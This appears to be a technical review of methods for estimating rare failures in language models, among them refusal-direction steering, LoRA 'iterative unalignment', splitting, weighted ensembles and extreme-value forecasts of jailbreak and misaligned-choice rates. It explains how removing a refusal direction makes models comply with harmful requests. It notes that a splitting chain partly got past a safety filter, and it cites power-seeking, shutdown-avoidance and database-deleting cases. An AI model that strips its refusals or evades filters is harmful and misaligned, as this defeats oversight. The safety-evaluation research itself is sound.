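Angell and colleagues, who ran the repeated-sampling experiment with 10,000 replies to each harmful request, designed their method with this problem in mind. They build the proposal by activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes on.

They average the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and take the difference. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is a candidate "refusal direction". Different layers and token positions give different candidates, and the researchers use another 32 requests of each type to choose one. Removing the chosen direction r from the activations a makes the model less inclined to refuse:

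new activations = a − λ (r · a) r

Setting λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting λ = 1 removes the direction completely. Strong steering produces more failures, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights less even. So the researchers often remove only part of the direction, and they adjust the proposal in two other ways.

One is mixing, where the proposal draws each token from a weighted average of the steered model's probabilities and the target's, so it can write anything the target can. But this protects less than defensive sampling on whole replies. If the target has a 10% share at every token, each token's ratio is at most 10, but the product over hundreds of tokens has no useful limit.

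The other is switching, in which the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, tokens are sampled from the target itself, so the probability ratio for each one is 1 and the weight stops changing. This works well for refusals, because whether a model refuses or helps is often settled within the first few words. It would presumably work much less well for a failure that develops late in a reply.

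The method therefore has three settings: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The researchers choose them with the cross-entropy method, an established way of fitting a proposal to a rare event. They generate replies under randomly chosen settings, then give every candidate setting φ a score:

score(φ) = Σ_i w(x_i) h(x_i) log Q_φ(x_i)

Only failures count towards the score. The score is highest for the setting that makes those failures most likely, with more weight on failures that the target itself is relatively likely to write. Scoring a setting requires a pass over the existing replies but no new ones. For the harmful requests, the researchers used 10% of the benchmark to choose one setting, then applied it to every request. The procedure uses only failures that some steered model has produced, so a kind of failure that none of them produces cannot affect the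 choice.

### Savings of ten to twenty times

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five open models as before. They drew 1,000 replies per request from the proposal and compared the results with plain estimates from 10,000 replies. Most pairs of estimates agreed closely. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The steering strength chosen by the cross-entropy method also gave smaller errors than the others they tried.

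This saving is useful but far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving in the toy example, where the failures matched perfectly. The evidence is also weakest for the rarest failures. At a probability of 0.0001, the 10,000-sample reference is very rough, so agreement with it can confirm the order of magnitude at best.

The comparison leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures, so it doesn't check the method's much lower estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². That may be right, but the estimate could also be this low because the proposal found only replies that the target would almost never write and missed likelier ones.

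The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless questions, measuring sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). For each trait they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. They found the steering direction by comparing responses that showed the trait with responses that did not. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a reply counted as a failure only if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

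Angell and colleagues acknowledge that steering requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester with only a chat interface can't use it. They also acknowledge that graders make mistakes and that they chose prompts on which failures were common enough to check. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling the unchanged model instead of a proposal model, and giving more of the budget to promising partial replies.

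With reweighting, a single grading mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the first toy example, a harmless reply has an average weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a real failure. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply among 500, the estimate rises by 0.004, or forty times the true rate. One such mistake in a plain sample of 5 million would barely change the estimate. However, a grader with the same error rate would make more mistakes in the larger sample, so it would bias both estimates equally on average.

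All the tests involved single exchanges with models that do not reason before replying. In principle, the method extends to reasoning models if the tester treats the reasoning and the answer as one long output. For a conversation, the tester would have another model play the user and multiply the weights of all the tested model's turns. Both extensions add tokens, often thousands, so the weights could easily become useless unless sampling switches from the proposal to the target early.

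### Training the proposal instead

Angell and colleagues' steering method also needs examples of the behaviour to find a direction, and actual failures to choose the settings. A tester may have neither for a failure that happens once in a billion outputs. Yang and colleagues developed a method, iterative unalignment, that can start before anyone has seen the failure.

The proposal begins as a copy of the target with a small set of trainable additions to its weights, a common technique known as LoRA. In each round of training it writes 128 outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the additions to increase

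surrogate − λ × divergence

The surrogate is a smooth score that should rise as the failure becomes more likely. If the failure is a particular token appearing in the output, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token across all positions. Training can then improve the score even when the token never appears. The divergence adds up, over every position, how far the proposal's next-token probabilities differ from the target's. It discourages training from putting all the proposal's probability on the first few ways it finds to produce the failure.

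During training, the method raises λ when the observed weights become too uneven, which keeps the proposal closer to the target, and lowers λ when the weights are even. Training stops after 300 rounds, or 38,400 outputs, and the tester then draws fresh outputs for the estimate.

A surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the surrogate could score only the delete command. The proposal would waste some samples on attempts without the required permissions, but the grader would discard those. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because it leaves some failures with too little probability and the divergence term can't recover them.

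Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events require a given token to appear somewhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others require three tokens, in a fixed order or in any order, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

None of these is a realistic safety failure, but the single-token events have reliable reference values, down to probabilities of about one in a billion. The researchers could add up the probabilities that the model gave a rare token at each position in ordinary outputs, stopping if it appeared, so they did not have to wait for it to appear. The harmful requests have no such reference values for checking estimates.

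The accuracy target was for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, reaching the target took about 1,100 samples with the trained proposal and about 92 million with plain sampling. Even including training, the proposal reduced computing time about 950-fold. For 10-token outputs, reaching the target took about 350 samples for GPT-2 and about 1,400 for Gemma-2. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may partly explain the difference.

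Training a proposal is only worthwhile for very rare events. The table shows results for three tokens in a fixed order, in 10-token outputs from GPT-2. The last column is the total compute for plain sampling divided by the total compute for the trained proposal.

| Tokens, in order | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from trained proposal | Cost ratio, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
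| the, was, and | 1 in 386 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

For an event with a probability of about one in 10,000, the trained proposal required more than twice as much compute as plain sampling. At roughly the same rarity, steering reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, but the tasks and measures of accuracy differ too much for a direct comparison. Events that needed three tokens in any order were harder because the proposal had to cover every ordering. For the rarest of these, with a probability of about one in 270,000, the trained proposal reduced total compute by a factor of 11.

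Yang and colleagues also compared their method with steering, but they left out the pipeline of Angell and colleagues because it requires examples and failures to start from. They trained their own steering vectors in two ways. Vectors trained with the same objective as the full method worked, but lost more of their advantage as the accuracy target tightened. Vectors fitted with a version of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable saving on 50-token outputs. Both kinds of vector acted on the whole output, with no switch back to the target model, so the results support training the weights over simple steering but do not show how well Angell and colleagues' pipeline would have worked.

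The large savings come from favourable conditions. Each event had an informative surrogate, but it is unclear what surrogate a tester would use for deception or subtle sabotage. The method trains a new proposal for each event and prompt, so a benchmark of 313 requests would require 313 training runs. The longest outputs were 50 tokens, and going from 10 to 50 roughly tripled the number of samples needed on GPT-2. It is unclear whether the weights would stay usable over a 500-token reply.

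### Choosing questions instead of answers

When a failure is rare because few prompts trigger it, changing how the model answers doesn't help much. The tester can instead apply the same reweighting method to prompts, much as Williams and colleagues proposed oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this for school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% correct). They use nine templates for word problems, and filling in the names and numbers gives about 100,000 questions per template. They test Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answers a question several times, and the question counts as a failure if the model's most common answer is wrong.

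The errors were highly concentrated in questions with certain numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, the fraction 2/7 appears in one blank in about 3% of questions, but in 82% of those that gpt-oss got wrong. The model repeatedly calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another problem, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

To exploit this pattern, the researchers again use the cross-entropy method. They first fill each blank at random, with every value equally likely. After each round, they raise the probability of the values that appear in questions the model failed, adjusting each blank separately. After ten rounds, they mix the learned distribution with the original one, giving the original a share of 10% to 50% so that no weight exceeds 10.

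The weight is the ratio of two question probabilities, both of which the tester has set. It doesn't depend on the length of the model's answer. The tester can calculate it without access to the model's internals, so the method works on Gemini, which Google offers only as a service.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the problem with 35 × 43. No other combination of model and problem exceeded 18-fold, and several showed almost no gain. The 156-fold saving was with majority votes of 16 answers, and it fell to about 1.1-fold with votes of four. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which are the ones the method can locate. Kim and colleagues say the method may be less effective for single answers, which is what most users get. They counted a vote of 16 answers as one sample, and to save computing they drew the votes from stored answers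 instead of generating new ones each time.

Tight estimates let the researchers distinguish models that ordinary benchmarks would rate as equally good. On a problem about fish, with votes of 16, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of questions and Qwen on 0.061%. Extending this to safety would be harder, because harmful requests don't come with a fixed set of blanks and a known probability for each value. A tester would have to write templates and decide how often each variant occurs in real use.

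The lowest failure rate the paper estimates from observed failures is 0.017%, about 17 times the five-nines level its title refers to. In nine of the 27 combinations of model and problem, the researchers found no failures in about 100,000 questions and could not apply the method. The method uses only failures it has already found to guide its sampling, so until it finds the first one, it works the same way as plain sampling.

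## Approaching rare outputs in steps

Importance sampling depends on a proposal model that fails in the same ways as the target, which a tester can't fully check. Splitting works without a proposal model. The tester reaches the failure through a chain of intermediate stages, each common enough to sample, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Physicists and engineers developed the technique to study rare events in particle simulations and structures.

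The stages come from a severity score, a graded measure of how close an output comes to a failure. If a failure is any output that scores at least L_m, and L_1 < L_2 < … < L_m are rising thresholds, then

P(score ≥ L_m) = P(score ≥ L_1) × P(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) × … × P(score ≥ L_m | score ≥ L_(m−1))

The equation is exact, because an output that clears a high threshold also clears every lower one.

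### One in a million as six stages of one in ten

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million. The tester draws 1,000 samples and sets the first threshold so that the 100 most severe pass. From those 100, the tester produces 1,000 new samples, all above the threshold, and again keeps the top 100. Each stage keeps one sample in ten, so six stages reach a probability of one in a million with 6,000 samples in total.

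If the samples are independent, each stage adds (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009, to the square of the relative error. Six stages add 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18 million samples to reach the same relative error. The advantage grows as the failure gets rarer. For a probability of one in a billion, nine stages with 13,500 samples in total give the same relative error, while plain sampling would need about 18 billion.

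The hard part is producing new samples above a threshold. One way is to slightly change an output that already clears the threshold and keep the change only if the result still clears it. Repeating this gives a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The other way is to apply the thresholds to unfinished outputs and have the model generate several continuations of each one that passes.

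Either way, the new samples are derived from the survivors and resemble them. If 1,000 related samples carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error in the example doubles to about 46%. A poor severity score does more damage, because if high-scoring outputs are no closer to failure than the rest, a stage uses 1,000 samples without getting the tester closer to one.

An early stage can also discard a whole route to failure. Suppose the failure can happen in two ways, each responsible for half of all cases, but one accounts for only 0.5% of the outputs that pass the first threshold. In about 61% of runs, none of the 100 surviving outputs takes that route. Unless a later change turns one kind of output into the other, those runs give about half the true probability. As with importance sampling, evaluators cannot detect this error from the data.

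### Rewriting the endings of stories

Dorman and colleagues apply a Markov chain to whole texts. They use TinyStories-8M, a roughly 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and have it write 100 tokens after a fixed opening about an animal in a forest. At each step, the program cuts the current story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and either keeps or rejects the new version.

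Instead of hard thresholds, the researchers use a gradually increasing bias. With φ(x) as the score of story x and P(x) as its probability under the model, the biased distribution is

P_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) × P(x)

The unmodified model writes each new ending, so its own probabilities cancel when the program compares two versions, and the chance of keeping the new one is

min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)))

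With λ = −1, for example, the program always keeps a version that scores a point higher, and 37% of the time it keeps one that scores a point lower. The researchers strengthen the bias over ten settings in each direction, so that each stage starts from stories close to the ones it needs. A standard estimator then pools the samples from all the settings and corrects for the bias.

The main score is the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

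4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A story with a high score is an unwanted output for a model that is supposed to write for small children. The researchers compared the chain with plain sampling of 4.2 million stories, using about 400 million tokens for each method. Plain sampling produced almost no stories with scores beyond the range found in the training stories. The chain produced scores well beyond that range and estimated probability densities that were orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates.

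Plain sampling finds no stories in that region, so nothing independent confirms the estimates there. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates in the tails by almost their own size. The researchers take this to mean that the order of magnitude is probably right.

A story can score highly because of a flaw in the scoring formula. One of the extreme examples has a character called Trurururu, and its text then degenerates into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The formula assigns this a high reading age because a very long nonsense word has many letters. With any flawed score, the chain will move toward text that the score overrates. If the grader is a language model, the chain could end up collecting replies that the grader wrongly rates highly.

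The histograms took on the order of a billion tokens for two scores and one prompt, which would cost $20,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. The method looks affordable for a few important prompts, but it would have to work on replies much longer than 100 tokens.

### Copying promising partial replies

Rewriting finished texts generates many tokens for versions that the program then rejects. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* applies a method from 1990s molecular simulation to replies while the model is still writing them. The program starts a fixed number of replies with equal weights that sum to 1. At regular checkpoints, it pauses the replies and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies replies in small groups and drops replies from large ones until all groups are the same size, keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

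Suppose 98 of 100 partial replies are refusing a harmful request and two have begun to help. Each has a weight of 0.01. After the checkpoint, 50 replies continue from the refusals with a weight of 0.0196 each, and 50 continue from the two helpful openings with a weight of 0.0004 each. If ten of the replies with helpful openings end as failures and no others do, the estimated probability of failure is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004.

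This estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. Let ψ(x) be the chance that a partial reply x will end in failure if the target model finishes it, and consider the weighted total

S = Σ_i w_i ψ(x_i)

At the start, every reply is empty and S equals the true probability. As the model adds tokens, ψ rises for some replies and falls for others, but its expected value stays the same because the model's own probabilities determine both the tokens and ψ. At a checkpoint, the program picks which replies to copy in proportion to their weights and divides the group's weight equally among the copies, so the group's expected contribution doesn't change. At the end, ψ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so S is the total weight of the failures. Poorly chosen groups therefore can't bias the estimate, though they can make it very noisy.

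The choice of groups matters a great deal in practice. The researchers had TinyStories-33M continue a prompt about a girl and an old cabinet, and counted a story as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. They estimated the probability of failure at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million direct samples. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples. The last column shows how many direct samples one sample from the new method is equivalent to.

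| How the program groups partial stories | Mean estimate | Runs that estimate zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Splitting on the toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain sampling. Hardly any text is toxic early in a story, so the classifier's score doesn't predict which openings will lead to toxic text. The researchers therefore first cluster the stories by the model's activations, which may indicate earlier whether a story will become toxic, and switch to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

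The twofold gain is modest, and it comes from the best of several versions. A version that used different activations gained 1%. Even with the best version, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 1.6 times the true probability. The paper reports 40 runs, although 2.9% of 40 is not a whole number. Forty runs are also few for measuring the spread of such a skewed estimate. Steering, the method of Angell and colleagues, did worse here, and the spread of its estimates implies a gain factor of about 0.6.

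The researchers also tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run and five runs. For a disinformation request with a 2.6% chance of failure, their estimates varied by about 20% of the true value, roughly what plain sampling would achieve with as many samples. For a request about illegal goods with a 0.25% chance, the estimates varied by about 27%, compared with the 62% or so expected from plain sampling. The method seems to help more with the rarer event, but both events are far more common than one in a million.

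A more distinctive advantage of working in steps is that the tester can reuse the stored replies if the definition of failure changes after the test, as it may when a developer revises its safety policy. The tester regrades the replies and adds up the weights again. The new estimate is still unbiased, because all the text comes from the original model and each finished reply's weight does not depend on the definition. An importance-sampling proposal may hardly ever produce the newly included failures, because the tester built it to find the old ones.

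In one test, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 raised the true probability of a failure from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from reused weighted-ensemble samples came within about 1% of the new value in the better versions of the method, while the estimate from reused steering samples was 58% too low. However, the new failures were milder cases of the old ones. If the revised policy covered something unrelated, the stored samples might contain very few examples of it, and the estimate would be unbiased but almost useless.

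### Moving through activations

Text is hard to change slightly, because replacing one token can alter the meaning completely. But the vectors inside a model can be moved by any small amount in any direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this property in a method called gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS).

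Their question is narrower than those above. A model reads random input and always chooses its highest-scoring next token, and they want the probability that this will be a particular token t. All the randomness is in the input. Just before choosing, the model has compressed the input into one vector, a, from which it computes a score z_j(a) for each token j in its vocabulary. The severity score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails its strongest rival:

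s(a) = z_t(a) − max_(j≠t) z_j(a)

The model outputs t when the margin s(a) is above zero. The margin also measures how close a vector is to producing t, so a vector with a margin of −2 is closer than one with a margin of −10.

The method first records vectors from ordinary inputs and fits a probability distribution, π, to them. It then raises the threshold on s in stages until it reaches zero. Within a stage, it moves each surviving vector u (in rescaled coordinates) by

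u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

Here h sets the step size, and ξ is random noise. The gradient term pulls the vector back towards typical values, so that the search doesn't reach vectors the model would never produce. The method rejects any move that falls below the current threshold, and accepts or rejects the others by a rule that preserves the fitted distribution.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on models with one, two and four layers. They used a benchmark by Wu and Hilton with eight kinds of random input and target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search directly for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The closest competing method was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of recorded vectors.

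Which of the two is better depends on how much an underestimate costs. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q by

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor produce about the same loss. GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models at this setting and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the loss from a tenfold underestimate is almost five times the loss from a tenfold overestimate, and QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would probably prefer overestimates, even from a less accurate method.

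The reference values for the rarest tokens are imprecise because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would contain only roughly four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion token. But Parulekar and Liu trace some of the severe underestimates to the fitted distribution, which doesn't describe the extremes of the real vectors well.

They also point out that the search may find vectors that no actual text would produce, so part of an estimated probability may belong to inputs that don't exist. Their evidence covers a single token, random input and models of at most four layers. Splitting can reach very small probabilities in activation space, but it is unclear whether it could do so for a harmful paragraph from a large model.

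### Using only prompts and replies

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only the target model's replies, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. It looks for prompts that make the model write at extreme length or repeat itself endlessly, which wastes computing time and could let an attacker run up costs.

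Splitting needs a way to make a small change to a prompt and a known probability for every prompt. RARETRAP gets both from a list of 200 random numbers, z, each drawn from a normal distribution. A small open model, the surrogate, turns the list into a prompt of 40 tokens. For position ℓ in the prompt, the method computes a point in the space where the surrogate represents tokens as vectors:

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

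Here, μ is the average of the surrogate's token vectors, and C is their covariance, which describes how they spread out. The matrix Q maps the 200 numbers into the larger space, and R_ℓ is a rotation specific to position ℓ. The researchers draw Q and the rotations at random once and keep them fixed. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. A slight change in z moves all 40 points slightly, but typically changes only some of the tokens.

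The splitting procedure is subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, sets a threshold at the length that the longest 10% of replies reach, and uses those 100 prompts as seeds. From each seed it changes the numbers in z a little at a time, and it keeps a new prompt only if the reply clears the threshold. This takes 900 new replies per stage. Once at least 10% of the current set reaches the target length, the estimate is

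p̂ = p₀^(m−1) × n_F / N

Here p₀ is 0.1, m is the number of levels including the first, N is 1,000, and n_F is the number of failures in the last set. The table gives some results with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Target model | Reply length that counts as a failure | Replies used | Thresholds on the way | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 tokens | 200 | none | 100% |
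| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning effort | 20,000 tokens | 1,900 | 3,706 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 tokens | 2,800 | 330; 562 | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 20,000 tokens | 3,700 | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 0.034% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning effort | 6,000 tokens | 3,700 | 492; 1,022; 2,243 | 0.023% |

For Sonnet at high effort, the chain passed three thresholds and about 335 of the last 1,000 replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used the entire token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

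Eshra and colleagues do not use splitting for the estimates that take only 200 evaluations, the minimum given in their abstract. They first test 200 prompts by plain sampling, and if at least 20 give a failure, a rate of 10% or more, they report that share and stop. This happened in 16 of their 40 experiments with open models.

Splitting adds little for GPT-5.4 either, since 1,900 plain samples would contain about 25 failures. The benefit is clearer for Sonnet at high effort, where 3,700 plain samples would contain about one failure. If the chain's samples were independent, its relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 replies to match that. The real saving is smaller because the samples are related.

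The researchers checked splitting against plain sampling in four experiments with open models, with five runs of each. The average splitting estimates fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked. The lowest estimate in the table is about one in 4,300, which is far higher than the probabilities of the failures that make splitting attractive in theory.

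A larger difficulty is that the probabilities refer to prompts, few of which resemble anything a person would type, because the method doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet but only about 30% by the fourth level, so part of the chain's progress probably came from getting past the filter.

The estimate also depends on the surrogate. When Qwen2.5-0.5B replaced Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of extreme repetition in Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 5.0% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Using the same surrogate allows comparisons between models, but a model that performs better on one stream of odd text may perform worse on another.

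### Failures that give no warning

Reply length suits splitting unusually well, because a 20,000-token reply must pass through every shorter length. Many dangerous acts have no such intermediate stages. An agent may do hours of ordinary work and then delete a database with a single command. A severity score based on its visible actions would stay at zero until that command, so all 1,000 samples in the first stage would tie. The tester would have no basis for choosing 100 of them, and the method would be no better than plain sampling.

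Most graders use coarse scales, which makes this worse. The grader in Angell and colleagues' experiment scores replies in steps of 0.25, which allows at most four stages. If only one reply in 100,000 scores above zero, the first stage alone takes hundreds of thousands of plain samples. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates and that their program doesn't correct for this bias.

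Dorman and colleagues accept the objection in part. They write that a property that is zero for almost all outputs needs a substitute that varies smoothly, which might come from expert knowledge or from a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). For the deleted database, a tester could give points for looking up credentials or listing backups. But the tester would again have to guess how the failure will happen, and the chain would favour deletions that follow the expected path.

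The weighted-ensemble approach offers a stronger answer, since a model's activations may show where a reply is heading before the text does. The activations only have to separate partial replies that are more likely to end in the failure from those that are less likely to, even if they can't predict it accurately. But the tester needs access to the activations. For models that don't provide it, the researchers suggest grouping partial replies with a separate text-embedding model, which would process only the visible text and so might miss the same early signs.

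GA-AMLS shows that a sudden event can have a graded measure inside the model, because a token's margin changes before the token ranks first. A destructive command also begins with some token, so a tester could in principle follow that token's margin through an agent's run. But the same token will often begin a harmless command, and the margin is a poor measure of a decision that the model makes over many steps of reasoning.

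None of the four papers tests a failure that lacks a graded score. Even the best version of the weighted ensemble relied on the toxicity classifier for the later part of each story. The experiment with random groups comes closest to a test without warning signs, and its estimate was zero in nine runs out of ten.

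## Extrapolating from failures common enough to count

Unlike replay, importance sampling and splitting, extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare failure without counting instances of it. The tester measures failure probabilities where they are high enough to measure, looks for a regular pattern, and extends it to cases where sampling would cost too much. This saves money and can also be safer. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

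Extrapolation works only if the pattern in the failures that were counted continues to the rarer ones. Some researchers extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. Others keep the prompt fixed and either extrapolate from a less safe model to the target model or work from the network's activations.

### The largest of many values

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Engineers use it to design flood defences, because a wall may have to hold back a flood that comes once in a thousand years when the river's records go back only a hundred. Suppose the water reaches 4 metres about once in ten years and 4.5 metres about once in a hundred. If each further half metre is again ten times rarer, the thousand-year flood reaches 5 metres.

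There is a mathematical reason to expect patterns like this. The average of many independent values tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution they come from. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the number of values grows (the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem). Values with a hard upper limit typically lead to the Weibull shape, and values with very heavy tails, such as large insurance claims, lead to the Fréchet shape. The Gumbel shape lies between them and applies to the normal distribution and many others whose tails thin out quickly.

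In the Gumbel case, the chance that the largest value stays below x is exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the position and β the spread. Far out in the tail, the chance S(x) that a single value exceeds x then has nearly the same form in x:

ln S(x) ≈ constant − x/β

This is a straight line, as in the flood example, so two points are enough to extend it. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how far out the line becomes straight, and a tester has data for only part of the line.

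### From the ten riskiest prompts to the riskiest of many more

In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied this theory to prompts. Among a hundred attempts to get instructions for a poison, even the most effective may have only a tiny chance of success. Among a hundred thousand, the most effective is likely to be much better. The method forecasts how much better. It starts from the per-prompt probability p of each test prompt, which the researchers call the elicitation probability, and converts it into a score:

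ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in ten has −0.8, and 99% has 4.6. The scores have no upper limit, so extending a line through them never gives a probability above 1.

The researchers take the ten highest scores among m test prompts. About i/(m + 1) of all prompts should score as high as the i-th highest, which gives ten estimates of S. They then fit a line by least squares, with a negative slope a:

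ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The score that one prompt in n exceeds is roughly the highest score among n prompts. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

If p is the riskiest prompt's probability of producing the failure, −ln p on the fitted line shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line on which p is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Between the two, −ln p shrinks by a third, and the forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

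| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Probability that it yields a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test prompts once, it would almost certainly produce no failures, but the forecast is that a set of 100,000 prompts would include one on which the model fails about once in 60 tries.

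The theorem does not require these scores to have a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues argue for one by analogy with training, where a model's loss tends to fall as a power law in the amount of computing used. Picking the riskiest of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is loose, and the case for the method rests mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

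### How close the forecasts came

To study misuse, the researchers chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of prompts above a chosen probability, and the chance of at least one failure if every prompt gets one reply.

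Separate tests covered misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 different system prompts giving it roles in areas such as sales or medicine.

The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the test scores. It is called the log-normal method because it makes −ln p log-normal. The many ordinary prompts largely determine the tail of this distribution, whereas the straight line uses only the ten riskiest prompts. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

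| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability among the system prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that lead to one | 1.0 | 4.1 |

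Most of the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, came from a minority of these forecasts. 72% were within a factor of ten, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With 900 test prompts and a forecast for 90,000, the case Anthropic highlights in its summary, 86% were within a factor of ten. Using more test prompts made the straight line considerably more accurate but hardly helped the log-normal method. The straight line was also safer, since 34% of its forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

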